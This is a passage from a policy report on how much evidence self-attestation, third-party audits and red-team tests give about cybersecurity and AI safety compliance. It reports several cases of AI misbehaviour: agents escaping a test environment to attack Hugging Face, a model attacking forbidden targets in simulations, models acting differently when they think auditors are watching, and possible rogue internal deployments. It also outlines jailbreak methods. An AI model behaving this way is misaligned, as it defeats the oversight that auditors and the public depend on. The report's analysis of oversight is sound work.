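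If the statement is false, the Justice Department can sue under the False Claims Act, which covers people who knowingly submit false claims to the government. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a contractor could owe three times the government's losses plus up to $27,018 for each false claim. Private citizens, including the contractor's employees, can bring these cases on the government's behalf.

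### Why most signatures carry little information

If every firm would sign whether or not it complied, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the signature would be no evidence of whether a firm complied. The hypothetical regulator from earlier expects 95% of compliant firms and 80% of non-compliant ones to sign, which gives a ratio of only 1.19.

Some non-compliant firms that sign an attestation are lying, and others wrongly believe that they comply. Suppose that out of 100 non-compliant firms, 50 don't know about their problem and all sign, while 30 of the 50 that do know sign anyway. A penalty might deter the 30 liars, but a firm that believes its own statement doesn't expect to be penalized. A better internal check might reduce the number of mistaken firms from 50 to 10, but without a penalty, many of the 40 firms that discovered their problem would lie about it.

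| Invented scenario | Non-compliant firms that sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of compliance after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check, no penalty | 80% | 1.19 | about 83% |
| Better check, no penalty | 64% | 1.48 | about 86% |
| Weak check, penalty deters every liar | 50% | 1.9 | about 88% |
| Better check, penalty deters every liar | 10% | 9.5 | about 97% |

No real penalty deters every liar, and a harsh one might also deter some compliant firms from signing, which would lower the ratio. But the example shows why penalties and internal checks each have little effect alone.

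Precise wording makes it harder for a non-compliant firm to sign an attestation honestly. Almost any company can say it takes security seriously, but a company with one unprotected administrator account can't truthfully say that all its administrators use two-factor login. An inspector could check that second claim in an afternoon. Naming a signatory mostly reduces mistakes, because an executive who must answer for the statement has a reason to ask staff for proof.

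Liability reduces lying, but only to the extent that firms expect to get caught. A $1 million penalty with a 5% chance of detection costs a liar $50,000 on average. Later inspections and legal protection for whistleblowers both raise that chance. Whistleblowers may know about problems that an inspector might not think to look for.

### What inspectors found at defence contractors

The defence rules were weak on wording and inspection. According to the Inspector General in 2023, a company bidding for a contract had to attest that it complied *or would comply* with the NIST list, and it could satisfy the list by planning to implement requirements it had not met. A bidder with serious weaknesses could therefore sign truthfully. Every bidder had to attest, so the signature also didn't help officials choose between them.

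For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the same office assessed nine contractors from a sample and found deficiencies at all nine, in areas such as passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities and data on removable drives. The inspectors drew the sample from 12,075 contractors, but it was not statistical, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole group. They found similar problems in later work. Across five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023, they consistently found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance with the requirements being audited, and in four of the five they found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication.

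These audits show that firms with basic weaknesses were signing and that officials were not checking. But they don't provide a likelihood ratio either, because they didn't measure how often compliant and non-compliant firms sign.

MORSE Corp claimed a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, and paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026). Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, an anonymous account of what appears to be the same case, adds that the contractor did not correct its score until three months after receiving a subpoena. It also reports seven cybersecurity settlements under the Justice Department's fraud initiative in 2025. Tens of thousands of contractors handle sensitive information, so a dishonest one could reasonably have expected to escape enforcement.

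### CMMC and its suspended second phase

In its defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Under the rule as described in the Federal Register (2024), officials may not award or extend a contract that specifies a CMMC level unless the contractor has a current passing result at that level and has affirmed its continuous compliance. CMMC assigns different assessors to different levels:

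| CMMC status | Information at stake | Who assesses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Routine contract information | The contractor, every year | In force |
| Level 2 (Self) | Sensitive unclassified information | The contractor | In force |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | Sensitive unclassified information | An accredited outside organisation | General requirement suspended |
| Level 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | The Pentagon | Planned for November 2027; timetable now uncertain |

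A higher level number usually means both more sensitive information and a more independent assessor. But the two versions of Level 2 have the same 110 requirements and differ only in who checks that they are met, so a buyer who hears that a company "has Level 2" doesn't know how strong the evidence is.

Even the outside certificates depend partly on self-attestation. They last three years, and a company official must affirm compliance every year in between, according to SPRS's *Affirming Official (AO) for CMMC Tutorial*, the Pentagon's guide for signatories.

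CMMC is in Phase I, in which the Pentagon can require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase II, which would have made outside assessments mandatory for roughly 80,000 companies, was due to start on 10 November 2026. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the Pentagon suspended Phase II in July, arguing that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and selected government assessments. The 110 requirements still apply, so it has given up only the stronger evidence it was about to demand.

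The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that contractors had sent over 1,100 responses to a request for comments and that more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies facing an expensive audit are not neutral judges of whether it is necessary. Davies made a better argument against CMMC, that it focuses too much on a company's security at a single point in time. In October, a task force outlined several short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

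In surveys for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, contractors' average self-reported score rose from −12 in 2024, as MeriTalk reported, to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. But Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 94% to 89% and then to 65%.

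The researchers surveyed the 302 contractors in May 2026, when most probably still expected Phase II to go ahead. The prospect of outside assessors may have led some companies to check their scores properly for the first time, which would be a good sign. Companies may also have knowingly inflated their scores to win contracts.

Liability also seems to encourage checking. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* describes a survey by Kiteworks, another vendor, in which 84% of contractors worried about liability for an inaccurate score and 92% had already involved legal or compliance reviewers. But 80% of the organisations with the weakest compliance scores were confident that their scores would survive a review. Some may have been right, since a low score would survive if it had been reported honestly.

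### The federal secure-software attestation form

The American government tried self-attestation for the software it buys. In March 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a form on which a software company's chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, attested that it followed certain secure development practices. These included protecting the systems on which it built the software and checking the code for vulnerabilities. A deliberately false answer could be a federal crime. Instead of signing, a company could submit an assessment by an accredited outside assessor.

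The form was strong on signatories and liability, but its wording was looser. One part required only a good-faith effort to keep the sources of the company's code trustworthy. Agencies also had no routine way to check the answers. An executive order by President Joe Biden in January 2025 would have required companies to submit supporting evidence and CISA to validate a sample of the attestations. President Donald Trump removed those plans in June 2025, before anyone could see whether inspection improved the answers. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement to collect the form in memorandum M-26-05, though agencies may still use it.

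### False statements under California's SB 53

SB 53 gives some legal force to what AI developers say about themselves. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their published frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. Developers still have some incentive to check their claims, because a developer that never did so would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

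The penalties are modest. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps them at $1 million per violation, applies them only to large developers, and lets only the Attorney General sue. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A California Legislature analysis records that another amendment dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Under the final act, developers still may not stop covered employees from reporting violations or dangers to public safety, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But the act doesn't require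 a named executive to sign the framework or the reports on new models.

The most specific public allegation under SB 53 in 2026 is that OpenAI did not follow its own published framework. In that framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and give it a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had published assessments under a different internal framework, but the Midas Project says these did not cover loss of control.

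OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the results of assessments under their frameworks. The allegation looks plausible based on the published documents. Outsiders could make it only because OpenAI's promise was specific. A company that had promised only to "consider relevant risks" would have been much harder to catch, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

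California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, agents running on such models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

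The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, although unfair competition claims can draw on violations of other statutes. OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If that is true, an OpenAI executive could have signed a false statement during the attack that the test environment was secure, and sincerely believed it. Better monitoring, rather than a larger penalty for lying, would have made that statement more reliable.

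### The case for self-attestation

The strongest practical arguments for self-attestation are cost and speed. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, records a business group's estimate that an AI audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another commenter replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing AI. Both may be right, since a frontier developer can easily afford a sum that would ruin a small software company.

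More money can't immediately produce more qualified assessors, though. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that CMMC had around 100 outside assessors when experts thought it needed thousands. If 80,000 companies needed a certificate every three years, each assessor would have to handle about 800 companies in that time. A company that assesses itself doesn't have to wait for an outside assessor.

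NTIA also acknowledges the objection that auditors lack established standards for AI. This is a weaker argument for self-attestation than it seems, because developers also need a standard before they can attest to anything definite.

Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else. They know about undisclosed training runs and abandoned tests that an outside auditor might miss. Similar reasoning led American aviation regulators to delegate parts of aircraft certification to Boeing employees. But this knowledge makes a developer's statement more reliable only if the developer is willing to share it, so it is a better reason to make developers answer precise questions than to accept their general assurances.

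A signature can also be useful even when it gives the regulator almost no information. It creates a record that prosecutors can use later, and preparing to sign may lead a company to find and fix problems. For low-risk products, that may be enough. The first version of CMMC, in 2020, required outside certification even at Level 1, but the Pentagon announced a revision in November 2021 that let companies at that level assess themselves. Sending an assessor to every company that holds routine contract information would probably have cost more than the harm it prevented. The EU AI Act allows self-assessment for most of the uses it classes as high-risk, where a mistaken or dishonest declaration could do far more damage.

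## Third-party audit

When a mistaken or dishonest declaration could do serious damage, regulators and buyers often want a third-party audit as well. Audits vary widely in how much work they involve. One auditor might query a single model for three weeks, while another spends a year inside the company with access to its staff and its models' weights, and both can truthfully say they audited the developer.

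### From criteria to follow-up

An auditor needs criteria to judge a company against. Under the Illinois act, these come largely from the developer's own framework, so a company that promised little can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. They want auditors to be free to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the ones a company prefers.

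The scope determines which systems, risks and parts of the company the auditor examines. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from an American digital rights group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which a correct finding about a frontier developer can mislead:

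- The auditor examines a well-controlled public product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the system changes although the model does not.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination.
- The company protects its public interface but not the model's weights, and a thief could run the stolen model without any of its safeguards.

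Auditors can't read every log and decision, so they take samples. Suppose a company approved 1,000 changes to its models and broke its own rules in 20 cases. An auditor who checks 25 changes at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 20. Checking 150 reduces that chance to about 4%. But these odds hold only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list. If the company chooses the files or leaves some off the list, even a large sample may include none of the violations.

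"Testing" can mean asking staff whether a safeguard works, reading a document about it, or trying to defeat it. An auditor who reruns some of the developer's tests learns whether the developer reported those results accurately. New tests can reveal problems that the developer never looked for, but they lose their value if the developer keeps the test questions and trains the next model on them.

The auditor then writes an opinion, and outsiders often see only a redacted version. A reviewer who has read the full text can tell them whether the redacted parts matter. Anthropic planned to ask the external reviewers of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview to comment on whether the report's redactions were appropriate.

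Finally, someone has to check that the company fixed the problems and that the auditor's opinion still applies. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. They propose that a certificate specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and that auditors flag or downgrade it when these change materially.

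### Auditing a process and testing a system

An auditor can examine how a company manages its AI or what a particular AI system does. To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, an auditor checks that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a procedure for correcting mistakes, and that staff follow them.

A SOC 2 report is also mainly about process. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests the controls, for example by checking whether the company closed the accounts of a sample of former employees. But neither an ISO/IEC 42001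 certificate nor a SOC 2 report requires anyone to find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

A company with a certified process can still sell a dangerous product, as the French manufacturer PIP did with its breast implants. But a buyer can learn something from a process audit that a test of one model can't show, because the company will use the same process for its next model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC that combines both approaches by pairing SOC 2 reports with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in their success.

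A process audit provides little assurance if the auditor didn't do the work. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, an American startup that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for its customers' security reports and writing the conclusions for audit firms that rubber-stamped them (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. Delve denied the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company replied that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

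Auditors reuse a lot of standard wording, so similar text alone is weak evidence of fraud. Identical test results at hundreds of companies would be much stronger evidence. A buyer who received just one of these reports could hardly have noticed the similarity, and buyers seldom have a way to compare reports.

### What each level of access permits

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a model can do something by getting it to do it. One successful attack refutes a claim that the safeguards always work, but a hundred failed attacks don't rule out that a different attack would succeed.

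*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an AI audit needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. It also lets auditors test a system from end to end without understanding how it works inside. But the paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice is too strong. According to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user was apparently an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mention in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the user, which makes this behaviour harder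 for an auditor to notice.

Grey-box access might add the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, or some of its internal activity, which helps auditors look for deliberate underperformance. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that white-box access also lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it, which means training it further. Fine-tuning is especially useful for checking that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model still can't do a task after auditors have trained it to, the claim that it lacks the ability is much more credible than if they had only asked it to do the task.

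Even with access to a model's weights, auditors can't tell whether the company ignored a warning from its own staff. To find out, they need what Bucknall and Chan call "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, data, documents and the findings of internal tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

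| Access | What a clean result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | These attempts did not produce the harm | Abilities that need better prompts or more training to bring out |
| Grey-box | The auditor also found no sign of underperformance in the internals examined | Signs elsewhere in the model; abilities that need more training to bring out |
| White-box | Strong attacks and further training did not produce the harm | Methods nobody tried; the company's other models and its conduct |
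| Outside-the-box | The company followed its procedures in the cases examined | Records that the company withheld or falsified |

Most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. They recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, count it against a company when it refuses access without adequate justification. Bucknall and Chan want auditors to disclose the access and methods they used, since readers can't otherwise interpret the result.

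### METR's reviews of company risk reports

METR, an American nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, has published several detailed reviews of developers' safety claims. In most of them, the developer writes a report arguing that its model poses little risk, and METR checks the argument and evidence. METR calls these reviews rather than audits, but Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count the first review as one of the earliest audits at the lowest level they propose.

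The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of these models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Between 20 August and 28 October 2025, METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests.

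METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, in effect a precise self-attestation. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's visible reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide suspicious thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's first answer looks like an honest mistake.

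METR could verify only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. It couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning because it thought Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad goals without visibly reasoning about them.

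METR conducted its next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February to 4 March 2026. It saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and asked more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, partly because models can recognise artificial scenarios. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to decide before release would not have that evidence.

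METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%". Even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would have been consistent with a 49% chance.

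Five employees originally gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing response from one of the five as a negative one. The other four had changed their answers. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

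METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concludes that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator who heard only that "METR agreed" would correctly believe that the risk was very low but would overestimate the strength of Anthropic's evidence.

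In the fourth exercise, METR wrote its own assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

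| METR's subject | Dates | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Could veto the review; METR reworded one minor point to protect secrets |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Could veto the review; made no redactions |
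| Internal agents at four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report |

Companies could withdraw silently from the fourth exercise, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. These disclosures make the report easier to assess, but a developer can still refuse to take part next time.

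Outside review also remains optional for some reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

### The Gujarat experiment

METR relies on AI companies for free access to their models, but it takes no money from them and is funded mainly by donations. In other industries, most auditors are paid by the firms they audit, and a randomised experiment in India shows that this arrangement can matter a lot.

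In the state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the estimated cost of doing one properly at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

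Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected half the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
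2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy, as measured by these re-checks.

The researchers also re-checked a random sample of the plants that stayed under the old system and found that 29% of audits there falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors.

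Plants also polluted less under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. Better evidence led to lower emissions, presumably because plants expected the regulator to learn how much they were polluting.

The experiment also provides a rare empirical figure for the likelihood ratio. The 29% is a share of all audits, including those of plants that were below the limit. The share of false passes among plants above the limit must have been higher, so a pass under the old system was weak evidence of compliance.

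The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They did find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Re-checks work well for pollution because a second team can measure the same chimney a couple of weeks later. For AI, re-checks would suit repeatable findings, such as a model's score on a fixed test, much better than an auditor's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

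### Remedies when the audited company pays

A company that chooses its auditor can also look for a lenient one. In the invented example from the first section, 90% of compliant firms and 30% of non-compliant firms pass an audit, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If every firm can try up to three auditors and publish only a pass, and the auditors' mistakes are independent, about 66% of non-compliant firms and nearly all compliant ones will eventually pass. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 1.5.

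Public registers can discourage this, depending on what they record. A list of approved auditors, like the one California is setting up, excludes unqualified firms but doesn't reveal abandoned audits. Recording every audit in a register when it begins would reveal them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, which disclose conflicts but don't remove them.

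Pooled funding addresses the conflict more directly, as long as companies can't choose who gets the money. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often use a threshold of 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but this would be hard to stay under in a small industry, because an auditor with five equally large clients gets 20% of its fees from each.

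Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation isn't enough. The state already limited how long an auditor could work for the same plant, but the next auditor also needed clients. Frequent rotation would be especially hard for frontier AI, where few auditors are qualified and each new one would have to learn how a complicated company works.

Auditors can also be audited themselves. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. The re-checks in Gujarat were a simple version of this, and an AI regulator could start by repeating a random sample of auditors' tests.

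In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff would find it hard to criticise their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This concern is reasonable, but an auditor who stays outside the company may never learn what to ask. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators itself and moving them between companies.

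### The objection that auditors have no settled standards

Brundage observes in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that safety standards are much better established for food and aircraft than for AI. An auditor can compare the contaminants in a food sample with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack. Desai similarly criticises the White House accord for not defining who may assess a developer or what independence requires. Two companies could fulfil it with assessments of very different rigour.

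Auditors can check facts without a standard of safety. For example, METR could tell that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response once Anthropic disclosed, in correspondence, that one employee had never directly answered the question. An auditor can also establish whether a company ran the tests it reported or followed its own release procedure. This is a good reason to begin audits now, but checking facts doesn't help an auditor decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

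Supporters also expect standards to develop through practice. Brundage and colleagues point to AEF-1, an early standard for frontier AI evaluations, under which evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and their payment can't depend on the result. The standard helps readers trust the assessor but doesn't define what counts as safe. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success for each audit before they see any results. Neither the auditor nor the company can then quietly weaken the criteria, though the criteria could still be too weak from the start.

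Writing detailed standards too early may lead companies to optimise for a checklist that misses the next kind of risk. Until better standards exist, regulators could ask auditors to assess each important claim separately instead of awarding an overall pass. METR already does this in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, rating the information and the reasoning behind each claim and then saying whether it agrees.

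## Red-team results and capability tests

Auditors and developers mostly rely on red-teaming and capability tests to find out how a model behaves. A capability test measures how well a model does a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Both methods can provide strong evidence that a system is dangerous, but they usually provide weaker evidence that it is safe. Readers can't judge how much weaker without details that developers often leave out of their reports.

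### How a red team works

A red team starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. It then defines the target behaviour precisely enough that two graders would agree on whether it happened. It must also decide who tests, how much time and money they have, what access they get, when they stop, and who grades the results.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, describes one such test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, AI systems instructed only to complete a cybersecurity test had attacked real computers, and AISI wanted to know whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do the same. It used other AI models to simulate the whole scenario, so no attack was real, and turned off the filters that normally block such activity.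 GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Because the filters were off, the test measured what the model would attempt, but not how often an attack would get past the released product's safeguards.

A red team's stopping rule affects what the team can report. A team that stops at its first success knows how long that success took, but not how many other weaknesses the system has. If a team instead tests until its money runs out and finds nothing, it can report only that it found nothing within that budget.

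Grading matters because a model can agree to help with a weapon and then give useless instructions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models, three AI judges rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote.

### Found failures and clean results

If a developer claims that its safeguards always block requests for help with a biological weapon, one confirmed bypass refutes the claim, even if the tester was an amateur who got lucky. As with black-box audits, failed attempts to bypass them can't prove the claim, and they support it only to the extent that the testers searched well.

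The likelihood ratio measures how much a clean result should raise confidence in the safeguards. Assume that a team always reports a clean result when there is no serious weakness. If a weak team has a 20% chance of finding a serious weakness that does exist, its clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. For a strong team with a 90% chance, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. Even if both teams write "We found no way past the safeguards," a regulator who was initially 80% confident in the safeguards should be about 83% confident after the weak team's report and about 98% confident after the strong team's.

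A single failure is weaker evidence against a more modest claim. One failure in 3,000 attempts refutes the claim that a safeguard never fails, but it is compatible with the claim that it fails fewer than one time in a thousand. Developers would be wise to make the modest kind of claim, because AISI found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

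A red-team failure is also evidence about a particular version of a system. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI then updated them several times. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The jailbreak therefore no longer shows that the safeguards are weak, but nobody outside OpenAI had shown that the final version was effective.

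### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, simple statistics can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, and the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

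For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but a service that handles a million similar requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many trials, so testing alone can't establish the extremely low failure rates that aviation regulators demand.

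A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to only about 0.16%, so it would modestly weaken a claim about ordinary error rates.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. Suppose the testers wrote 30 basic questions and reworded each one 100 times. If all versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

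### Attackers and changed use

Attackers don't send requests at random. Even if they did, an attacker facing a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts, as many as the testers made. The attacker can then reuse and share whatever worked, so a failure that was rare in testing can become routine.

Real attackers also learn from their failed attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* describes four families of automated attack, run against two models with 7,826 harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's replies. A test using only fixed attacks could have produced a very low upper bound on the success rate, but that bound would not apply to persistent attackers.

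The bound can also stop applying without an attack if the model's use changes. A company might test a customer-service model on 3,000 English questions, then start selling it in Brazil or let it issue refunds. The old results are still accurate, but the trials no longer represent what the model does.

### Scores that are too low or too high

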